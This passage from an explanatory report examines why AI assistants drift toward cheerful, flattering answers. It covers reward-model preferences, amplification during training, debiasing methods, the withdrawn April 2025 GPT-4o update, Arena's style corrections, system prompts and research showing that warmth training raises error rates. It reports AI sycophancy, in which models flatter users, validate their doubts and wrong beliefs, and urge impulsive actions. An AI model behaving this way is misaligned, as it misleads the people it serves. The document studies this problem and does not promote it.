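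That result is close to the 50-to-50 row of the table, where training changes nothing. But the rewrites replied to questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and GPT-4o had instructions to validate the user's view as well as add cheer. Participants who enjoyed the tone may have objected to the agreement. An even split can also hide strong disagreement. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report for these pairs implies that the three judges were unanimous on only about a fifth of them, compared with a quarter if each judge had picked at random.

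### Which way reward models lean

If people are nearly indifferent on average, a large effect on tone requires a reward model or an AI judge with a stronger preference than theirs. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for this by giving the same pairs to four open reward models and to three general-purpose models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). For each feature, they report the skew, which is the share of pairs in which the model favours the exaggerated version, and the miscalibration rate, which is the share in which its choice differs from that of most human judges.

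The reward models diverged from people most clearly on features unrelated to cheerfulness. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. They chose flattering answers about as often as people did, or slightly less often. The miscalibration rate for those answers was still 40.6%, so the models often chose flattery for different questions than people did. Part of that disagreement must come from the three human judges, who rarely agreed with one another.

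The three AI judges, by contrast, chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time. A reward model trained on labels from a judge that picks flattery 80% of the time would learn a reward gap of about 1.4, seven times the gap in the "Great question!" example. Even at β = 1, that gap would raise the share of flattering answers from 10% to 31%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the markers of cheerfulness more directly. They collected answers that contained a particular feature, deleted it, and checked whether seven judges preferred the original or the edited version. The table gives the percentage of pairs the original won, counting each tie as half a win. Each test used 200 pairs, so results between about 43% and 57% could be due to chance.

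| Judge | How it works | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | General model acting as judge | 87 | 81 | 89 |
| Skywork-Critic | Model trained to write judgements | 97 | 78 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model | Compares two answers | 71 | 64 | 48 |
| FsfairX | Scores one answer at a time | 15 | 29 | 60 |
| ArmoRM | Scores one answer on several qualities | 55 | 35 | 29 |
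| OffsetBias | Scores one answer at a time | 28 | 38 | 31 |
| Zephyr | Chat model whose probabilities serve as scores | 27 | 72 | 21 |

Of the 21 results, ten favour cheerfulness, nine go against it and two could be due to chance. All three reward models that score one answer at a time, the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning, preferred answers without exclamation marks. Training an assistant with FsfairX would probably lead it to use fewer emojis, while using GPT-4 Turbo to label the training data would probably lead it to use more. Seven judges are too few to tell whether the difference comes from how they work or from the data they were trained on.

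A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the score gap, which is an input to the amplification formula. A reward model might favour exclamation marks in 80% of pairs by a margin so small that training would hardly change the assistant's answers, or in 55% of pairs by a large one. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues report the gaps needed to predict how common cheerful answers would become.

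Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examine the scores themselves in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, though only for one-token answers. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens each) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the scores with dictionaries that rate words as positive or negative. In eight of the ten models, the score rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones.

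Positive words are the right answers to that question, so the result need not reflect a bias towards cheerful language. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and on average the steeper slope moved to the negative side, although only five of the ten models showed this individually. The reward models were thus most sensitive to differences among words that suited the question. The experiment has little bearing on whether adding "Great question!" to a tax explanation would raise its score.

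Christian and colleagues add to the evidence that reward models disagree. Of two models from the same developer, one ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, while the other favoured "freedom" and "opportunity". They also found that reward models were more alike when they started from the same pretrained model, even after allowing for how well they scored on a standard test. Some of a reward model's preferences may therefore come from the pretrained model rather than from the raters' choices.

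Developers often choose among reward models by their scores on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer counts as correct, and parts of this test favour a friendly tone. Cheng and colleagues found that the correct answers in its chat section were significantly more human-like, and that an answer beginning "Sure, I can help with that!" could be marked correct over one that went straight to the point. The reasoning section showed the opposite pattern. In one set of its mathematics problems, the word "I" appeared in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. A developer who cared most about the chat score might unintentionally pick a reward model that favours eager openings.

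### Amplification during training

The most direct evidence of amplification concerns lists and bold type. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing lists from a large set of preference pairs. A reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, or at most about 500 pairs, it chose them 77.5% of the time. Adding the same share of pairs favoring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

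This experiment shows how little data it takes to teach a reward model a preference about a feature that is rare in its training data. It doesn't show that reward models amplify a slight preference, because every added pair favoured the list and the two answers were otherwise identical. Real raters who lean 55 to 45 give a much weaker signal. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test emojis or exclamation marks. A few hundred consistent judgements might have a similar effect for emojis, which appeared in only about 1–2% of answers in two of the datasets they examined.

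The researchers then trained chat models with biased reward models, and the chat models used more lists and bold type than before. This happened even with the reward model whose training data they had cleared of both features. The size of the effect also depended on the training method. In offline training, the developer collects one batch of answers from the model, has the reward model score them, and trains on the results. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers as it changes, and the reward model keeps scoring them. After 20,000 prompts with an online method, the model used bold type and lists about as much as it did after 60,000 with offline training, and further online rounds increased its use well beyond that level.

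This probably happens because each round starts where the last one ended. Once a third of the answers contain lists, the next batch contains many more examples for the reward model to favour. The process doesn't depend on lists, so it would also amplify greetings if the reward model favoured them. Zhang and colleagues set β at 0.1 for one training method and started it at 0.01 for another. At 0.01, a reward gap of 0.2 would put "Great question!" at the start of practically every answer if training ever reached the optimum.

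There is less evidence about tone, and it is mixed. Before testing their less human-like model, Cheng and colleagues trained another version on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs. That version also came out less human-like than the original. Ordinary preference data had made the tone less chatty, as expected from their results on the five datasets.

Yet Cheng and colleagues also found that assistants' answers were slightly more human-like than ordinary web text, which they attribute to training after pretraining. If preference training tends to reduce a human-like tone, the imitation of sample answers is a more likely source. The comparison can't confirm this, because a conversational reply will sound more personal than a typical web page no matter who writes it.

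In a more recent experiment, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026, *BIASREDUCER*) trained two small chat models with an existing open reward model and had Claude Sonnet 5 assess the results. The average sycophancy score rose from 0.06 to 0.08 for one model and from 0.06 to 0.11 for the other. These increases are small, and they concern what the models told users more than how cheerfully they wrote, but they show that an off-the-shelf reward model can increase flattery without being altered to do so.

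### Removing an unwanted preference

Deleting the examples that teach a reward model a bias works poorly when the feature involved is common. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold type or lists, they lost 57% of their data. The resulting reward model was almost neutral about both features, but its accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. They had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one for the unwanted feature. Training pushes everything that correlates with the feature into the second score, which the developer then ignores. This reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53% with no loss of accuracy on the harder chat questions.

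Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples instead. They took rejected answers, rewrote them to exaggerate a bias, and trained the reward model to keep rejecting them. This greatly reduced the reward models' preference for vagueness and jargon. The models' skew toward sycophancy was already smaller than people's. The method reduced it further, and disagreement with human judges went from 40.6% to 44.4%, a change within the margin of error. Developers may therefore gain nothing by correcting for flattery without first checking whether a reward model favors it too much.

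Several methods from 2026 edit a finished reward model instead of retraining it, and some specifically address cheerful punctuation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats a preference for exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", as one of five style biases, and measures it by counting the exclamation marks in each reply. This count doesn't distinguish cheerful uses, such as "Great question!", from urgent ones, such as "Call an ambulance now!"

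Liu and colleagues list emoji use, length and sycophancy among the features their method can correct. A typical reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers and takes a weighted sum of them as the score. The researchers find the combination of those numbers that tracks a feature such as emoji use, and reduce the weight on that combination. For each new collection of answers, the method corrects only the features that influence the scores most.

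Editing five reward models in this way raised their accuracy on three tests of bias by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on a test built from users' votes in which style and preference conflict, where accuracy rose from 33% to 51%, about as good as guessing. Liu and colleagues then repeated their training runs with an edited reward model. The sycophancy scores ended at 0.04 and 0.03, below where the chat models had started, and the judge rated the answers' quality about the same or higher. They don't report how much the emoji correction contributed on its own.

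Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, are less optimistic about sycophancy. They measure the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between texts with and without a feature, then subtract that component from later calculations. This reduced biases about the length and position of an answer, as well as a penalty on hedged answers, but it failed on sycophancy. To test for sycophancy, they took questions that each reward model answered correctly without help and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Subtracting the component for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

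The two results don't necessarily conflict. Liu and colleagues measured how sycophantic the trained models' answers seemed to a judge, but not whether the models had also become less willing to agree with a correct user, which is the side effect that Fein and colleagues found. Flattery in the wording may also be easier to remove than a tendency to side with the user on facts. If so, some parts of the cheerful tone would be easier to correct than others. Exclamation marks would be easy, because they are a simple surface feature, like length. Compliments would be harder, because a correction that lowers the score of every compliment would also discourage the earned ones. Fein and colleagues didn't test emojis, exclamation marks or compliments, so this is a prediction.

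A friendly manner could also earn reward in another way. All five reward models gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. If a reward model gives higher scores to the style of a chatbot that greets everyone warmly, it may reward the greeting as part of that style, and a correction aimed at exclamation marks would leave the rest of the style in place.

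In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) replaced a single opaque score with a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria. They turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 criteria and had a language model score answers on the relevant ones. Because each weight is visible, they could see that the reward they had fitted to AI feedback encouraged sycophancy, and they changed it. Models trained on the corrected reward were much less swayed by users' stated opinions, even on topics outside the training data. The list has separate criteria for feedback that is too harsh or too soft, so a developer can discourage gushing reviews of a user's work without rewarding unkind ones.

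## How user votes, system prompts and tone settings shape the released assistant

An assistant's tone keeps changing after its first release. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its answers, visitors to comparison sites vote on them, and the developer can train the next version on the results. These votes are cheap to collect and come from people with real questions. But most voters haven't checked the answer, so they can favor one with a pleasant tone even when its content is poor.

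### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and had to withdraw the new version within days. It began releasing that version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

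OpenAI's first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had meant to improve the default personality but had relied too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the model had gone well beyond compliments by validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions.

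The longer account also describes how training changed. ChatGPT's reward combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, and every user who clicks a thumbs button is now one of those evaluators.

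An extra signal can have this effect even if the developer leaves the original one unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal lowers an answer's score by 0.3 for opening with flattery and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.5. Averaging the two signals would raise the score by 0.1. If the model initially flatters in 10% of its answers and the drift penalty β is 0.1, full training would reduce that share to below 1% with the primary signal alone but raise it to 23% with the average.

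OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The account includes no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that data.

Several checks failed to stop the release. Automated tests of behaviour gave generally good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch said this one felt slightly off, and some worried more about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".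 It has since promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

The testers had noticed a change in the model's manner, and the content of its answers had changed too. One case isn't enough to conclude that a new tone usually signals sycophancy, but here the change in tone was the closest thing OpenAI had to a warning.

### How Arena corrects for style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns millions of visitors' votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model one score. If voters reward long or decorated answers, a model can climb by writing that way. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, tried to separate the two effects by giving style its own terms in the formula:

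P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …)

Here s is a model's strength, each z measures how much more of some feature A's answer has than B's, and each c is the weight that voters seem to place on that feature. The regression estimates the strengths and the weights together from the same votes. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, each z starts as a proportional difference:

z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

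The length feature is 0.02 when an answer of 520 tokens is compared with one of 500, but 0.33 when an answer of 40 tokens is compared with one of 20, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that their weights could be compared. Length had a weight of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold type (0.019). If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one unit longer than an equally strong rival wins about 56% of the time, while an answer that is one unit higher on lists wins less than 51% of the time.

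The correction moved some models a long way. A rank of 1 is best.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three of these models tied for sixth place before the correction and ranked as far apart as fourth and eighteenth after it. Claude 3 Opus gained most from the correction for formatting, which suggests that it used less formatting than its rivals. OpenAI's leading entry stayed first in every version of the ranking, so a model whose style wins votes can still keep its place when style is corrected for.

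LMSYS points out that answers that reason step by step tend to be both longer and better, so correcting for length takes away some credit that the model earned. The regression can't separate the effect of thoroughness from the effect of length alone.

In April 2025, LMArena tried adding tone to the length and formatting controls in its analysis of votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each conversation into one of five categories by the chatbot's manner alone. The definition of "very positive" included "extremely enthusiastic" and "very cheerful", which makes this the closest large-scale measure of how cheerfulness relates to users' votes. The researchers also counted emojis, and fitted the regression once with length and formatting included and once with only tone and emojis.

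| Feature | Weight with length and formatting included | Weight with tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Answer length | 0.2381 | (left out) |

These weights help show whether voters like cheerfulness or just longer answers, which the exclamation marks in Arena's votes left unclear. Accounting for length and formatting shrinks the weights for the positive and neutral tones by a third to a half, so part of the apparent preference for cheerfulness was a preference for longer or more elaborate answers. A small preference remains, with the weight on a very positive tone about an eighth of the weight on length. Emojis slightly hurt a model's chances, if they matter at all.

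The effect looks much larger in the uncorrected figures, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and positive ones 55% of the time. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later copy of the post, concludes that people generally prefer emotional expression to dry, factual replies. But raw win rates also reflect which models wrote the answers, and the recent models on the site were more expressive than older ones. If those models were also better, their answers would have won more often regardless of tone. A developer who trains a reward model on raw votes has the same difficulty separating tone from quality.

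Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which a simple liking for cheer doesn't explain. This is probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and are disappointed when it won't.

The sample answers in the post also illustrate how little tone reveals about accuracy. The rudest answer correctly calls a question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge nonsense. The neutral one fails a word puzzle, and the negative one says a girl has seven sisters when she has one. The most cheerful opens with "A very specific and delightful question!", names James Dean as the owner of a Doberman called Kirk, and describes their life together at length. William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk and kept Dobermans, is more likely to be the right answer, but a voter who enjoyed the Dean story would have had no reason to doubt it. Five chosen examples can't show which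 tone is more accurate on average.

### The Llama 4 entry

When Meta announced its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena. The score came from an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which differed from the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests.

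According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the published answers were longer than usual, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi complained that nearly every answer opened with praise such as "That's a very insightful question!", though this is one reader's impression.

The experimental version ranked second on the leaderboard. It fell to fifth under the correction for length and formatting, and the later correction for tone also lowered its rank. The version Meta released ranked 32nd. If the two versions had differed only in length and formatting, the correction should have brought their ranks much closer together. The experimental version may have had other qualities that voters liked, such as humour, or it may have given better answers. A regression with one weight for each feature can also miss the effects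 of combined features, such as a joke that works only in a long reply. The ranks exaggerate the gap somewhat, because many models had nearly equal scores.

Arena tightened its rules, and its policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants an early score for a model to confirm in writing that it will release the same one. Companies may still test several unreleased versions anonymously, and Arena shares the results and conversations with them. A developer could therefore enter a plain version and a bubbly one and release whichever gets more votes. The rules don't forbid this, and the released assistant would then have the tone that voters chose.

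LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* records that the ranking corrected for style had become the default view by October 2026. In July 2026 Arena had also started to check accuracy directly. Search agents looked up more than two million claims from the contests and estimated how likely each was to be true, and Arena offered an optional ranking that weights these checks at 25% and users' votes at 75%. The accuracy estimates and the votes were only weakly correlated. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy counted for more, although some loss is expected whenever the top scorers on one measure are re-ranked on another.

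Arena defends votes for style because a chatbot has to communicate well and readers should judge whether it does. It worries that an attractive answer will hide mistakes. Correcting for style addresses this only indirectly, because it penalises a long, charming answer whether it is right or wrong.

### What a system prompt can change

Retraining a model on users' votes takes time. A system prompt takes effect as soon as the company saves it, which is why OpenAI reached for one on that Sunday night. A language model computes the probability of each next token from all the text before it, and the system prompt is part of that text:

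P(next token | system prompt, conversation so far)

A system prompt does not change the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a model opens a fifth of its answers with "Great question!" and an instruction against praise cuts that to one in a hundred. If the company deletes the instruction, the share returns to a fifth. The tendency remains in the weights, so people who use the same model through another product, with a different prompt, will still see it. OpenAI's patch worked this way. OpenAI said the patch reduced much of the harm, but it still replaced the model the next day.

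Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its own chat products, so anyone can follow how it has tried to control Claude's manner. *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) reported that publication began in August 2024, with prompts dated 12 July. Anthropic evidently wanted Claude to be willing to help without repeatedly saying so. One prompt described Claude as "happy to help" with writing, mathematics and other tasks. According to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, others told it to avoid unnecessary openings such as "Certainly!", "Absolutely!" and "Great!"

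The instruction for Claude 4, in May 2025, went further and barred Claude from beginning by calling a question, idea or observation good, great, fascinating or "any other positive adjective". Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, reads this as a quick response to the GPT-4o affair a month earlier, which came too late for Anthropic to retrain the model. He notes that Anthropic had dropped older instructions, such as one against hackneyed imagery in poems, once training had fixed the problem. The timing makes his explanation plausible, but "Great!" had been on Anthropic's list since the previous July, so the company had been struggling with Claude's openings long before OpenAI's update.

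*Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which usually go up after somebody has done something foolish. On that view, a ban on opening with praise is evidence that Claude used to do so, but weaker evidence about what it does now. The rule also covers only the start of a reply, so a model could obey it and still compliment the user in the last line.

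A Claude prompt that ziyunli reproduces in *Delta prompts* rules out emojis unless the user asks for them or has just used one, and calls for restraint even then. The tone therefore depends on the user, so two people could accurately describe the same assistant in quite different ways.

Anthropic often changes its published system prompts. Willison (2026) turned them into a dated file history that shows the edits from one model to the next, such as those between Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) discusses the September change from Fable 5.0 to Fable 5.1 and describes both a model's quirks and the product's design as moving targets. An instruction that one model needs may make the next one curt.

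The Fable 5.1 prompt also instructed Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", since it is honest by default and can just make its point. Willison describes this as a response to a common complaint. Readers may take such words as evidence of honesty, even though any speaker can use them. Another addition calls for focused answers in which "disclaimers and caveats are brief". Like the rules against preaching in Google's Project Mint, this instruction could remove useful warnings along with the padding.

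These instructions may also weaken as a conversation goes on. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They gave chatbots system prompts, let them talk to each other, and checked at each stage whether the chatbots still followed their instructions. With Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, they found a marked decline within eight rounds. They attributed it partly to the prompt receiving less attention (the weight a model gives to earlier text) as the conversation grew. The models are old and the instructions were not specifically about cheerfulness, so the eight-round figure should not be applied to current assistants. The mechanism still suggests a particular risk for tone, because after twenty enthusiastic replies, one line asking for restraint is a small part of the text the model is weighing.

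A company can also ask for more warmth in the system prompt, at some cost in accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues have measured.

### The Model Spec on tone

OpenAI sets out its wider aims in the Model Spec. The 2025 versions called for a "rationally optimistic" assistant and said that it exists to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them. When someone asks for criticism of their work, the assistant should act as a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". It may sympathise with a user's reasons for holding an opinion, but the facts in its answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question.

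This distinction is close to the one between tone and content that much of the research depends on, and OpenAI had made it before April 2025. The April model broke the rule anyway. OpenAI acknowledged that the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy and that stating a goal is not enough without tests. A written policy shapes the assistant only through the training and tests that apply it, and in April users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings encouraged sycophancy.

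On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that more capable models need judgement for cases that instructions don't cover, and says it is exploring ways to teach them the reasons behind the principles. A detailed rule such as "don't praise the question" can be silly when, for example, a child has asked a really good one. But outsiders can check whether an assistant follows such a rule much more easily than they can judge whether a gushing reply shows too much care or the right amount.

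### The GPT-5 dispute and the tone settings

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, four months after some users had complained that ChatGPT was too flattering. In the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, the company described the new model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and said that it used fewer unnecessary emojis. Many users complained that GPT-5 was too cold, flat or businesslike and asked for the old model back. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

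On 15 August OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer and friendlier, with small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", because people had found it too formal. OpenAI said that these were not flattery and that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. That same summer, Anthropic used its prompt to forbid Claude from opening with such remarks. Both companies were trying to avoid sycophancy, but they disagreed about whether routine praise is sycophantic or just good manners.

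The complaints are poor evidence of how many people want a warm assistant. Satisfied users rarely write in, and some of those who did would have been annoyed to lose a familiar product overnight, whatever the new one sounded like. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides tone. But the dispute shows that some users value warmth enough to ask for an older model, while others had found that model's manner unbearable. After the April rollback, OpenAI had already conceded that no single default could suit the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, and it had promised a choice of personalities.

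GPT-5 arrived with four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. In December 2025 OpenAI added separate controls that let users turn warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headings and lists up or down. Treating warmth and enthusiasm separately makes sense, because someone who has had bad news may want sympathy without exclamation marks. It is less certain that the model can keep them apart, because when Cho and colleagues asked models for one style, others changed with it.

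Anthropic lets users set more of the tone in their own words. According to its documentation, it uses the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 to have Claude direct people who want a different tone to a preferences field, where they can describe it, and to a separate feature for writing style.

Tone settings let people with opposite tastes use the same product, but they work best for users who know what they want. Someone who finds the assistant pleasant has no reason to look for a setting, even if the pleasant tone is leading them to accept bad answers. The company's choice of default therefore still matters.

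### Engagement or preference

There are two common explanations for a cheerful default. One is that companies make assistants friendly so that people will come back, stay longer and keep paying. The other is that companies are giving people the friendly assistants they want.

OpenAI's testing gives the commercial explanation some support. Its A/B tests record usage patterns as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices, so increased use can count in a new version's favour. Meta may have had a different commercial motive with Llama 4. It did not release the chatty version, so that version could not increase daily use, but it gave Meta a high score to advertise.

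There is also evidence that the cheerful tone reflects what users prefer. Visitors to Arena vote without knowing which company's model wrote each answer, and they slightly favour cheerful answers even when length and formatting are taken into account. Users also asked for GPT-4o's return without any prompting from OpenAI. Commercial pressure does not always produce a cheerful assistant, either. Anthropic competes for many of the same customers, yet it has told Claude for two years to leave out compliments.

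But the preference on Arena is too small to justify a greeting and a compliment in every reply. If assistants are much more cheerful than these votes suggest, either people want more cheerfulness from an assistant they use every day than the votes indicate, or training has exaggerated a slight preference, as the reward formula predicts. Either explanation could be true without anyone having chosen a cheerful tone to keep users hooked.

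The two explanations are hard to separate because a thumbs-up is evidence for both. It shows what a user prefers, and a product that collects more thumbs-ups will probably keep more customers. The explanations are easier to tell apart when people enjoy an answer now and regret it later. That seems to have happened in April 2025, when the users in the A/B test liked a model that OpenAI withdrew within a week. If the company had cared only about immediate reactions, it would have had good reason to keep the update. But it was also facing public ridicule, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that it put users' interests first.

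OpenAI said afterwards that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback. How much that changes depends on how the company measures satisfaction. If it asks people weeks later whether the advice was good, flattery should lose some of its advantage. If it counts how often people return, it will rate a lonely person who can't stop talking to a flattering assistant as one of its most satisfied users.

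## What happens to accuracy when a model is trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to be warmer and compared their mistakes before and after, publishing the results in *Nature* in April 2026. All five made more mistakes on average after the training, and the researchers concluded that warmth was probably the cause. Outsiders can run experiments like this one, though they can't check the internal tests that OpenAI ran on the warmer GPT-5.

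### How the researchers made the models warmer

The researchers started with ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. After filtering unsuitable material, they drew equal numbers of factual questions, creative tasks, technical problems, requests for advice, refusals and other exchanges, for a total of 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to sound like a message from the user's closest and most supportive friend, with instructions to keep the meaning and every fact.

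The researchers fine-tuned Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten answers. ("8B" means 8 billion weights.) Warmth, which they measured with SocioT, rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the versions saved after two passes. Human raters also found the new versions warmer than the originals.

The test had 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite a common misconception, 500 medical exam questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers reworded the medical questions to sound like something a user might type, with phrases such as "My brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. On a sample of 235 answers, it agreed with one human marker 90% of the time and with the other 86%, while the two humans agreed with each other 96% of the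 time.

### How much accuracy fell

Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, after allowing for differences between models and tasks.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added remarks about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the assistant, or how much was at stake. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, as in "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the assistant. Happiness, anger and closeness made no significant difference.

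In the 2025 version of their paper, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm models made more mistakes than the originals even when the user didn't suggest a wrong answer. Across all the moods and situations they tested, the gap in error rates was 7.6 percentage points without a wrong suggestion and 11.0 with one. The suggestion therefore added about 3.4 points, so not all of the 11-point gap is sycophancy.

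The averages also hide large differences between models. The 2025 version lists each model's accuracy in each situation, and the table below shows how many percentage points each model lost through warmth training.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
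| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Simple average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The simple averages differ slightly from the published figures, which come from a regression. Sadness widened the gap in three models and narrowed it in the other two, including GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five. The finding about sad users may therefore not hold for more capable models.

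The abstract gives the increase in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points", but that range describes the worse cases, and the average was 7.43. Of the 90 combinations of model, situation and belief in the full breakdown, about a third had an increase of at least 10 points, nearly all of them from Mistral Small and Qwen 32B. The largest was the 27.5 points in the table. These figures average over all four tasks, so the increase on a single task could be larger.

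The press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gave the increase in errors in per cent instead of percentage points, stating that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model gets 20% of questions wrong, 10 per cent more mistakes would raise its error rate to 22%, while an increase of 10 percentage points would raise it to 30%. In per cent, the average increase was about 60%, because errors on some tasks were rare to begin with.

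### The four controls

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the warm models' general ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most scores barely changed, but on MMLU Llama 8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2% and GPT-4o fell from 84.3% to 82.2%. The GPT-4o drop was small, but more than chance would easily explain. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

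A company that ran only these standard tests would have missed most of the problem. But the standard tests differ from the main ones in format as well as subject. On MMLU the model picks one of four options, whereas on the main tests it writes prose, where a friendly style is freer to change the answer.

Warm answers averaged 734 characters and original answers 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 points to 6.99. However, length includes reassurance as well as facts, so a warm answer probably contains less information than an original of the same length, and the adjustment can't correct for that.

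To test whether any change of style would cause errors, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the warmth from the rewritten answers, then used them to train cold versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Since the cold models were trained on the same conversations, this is good evidence that the conversations alone didn't cause the warm models' higher error rates.

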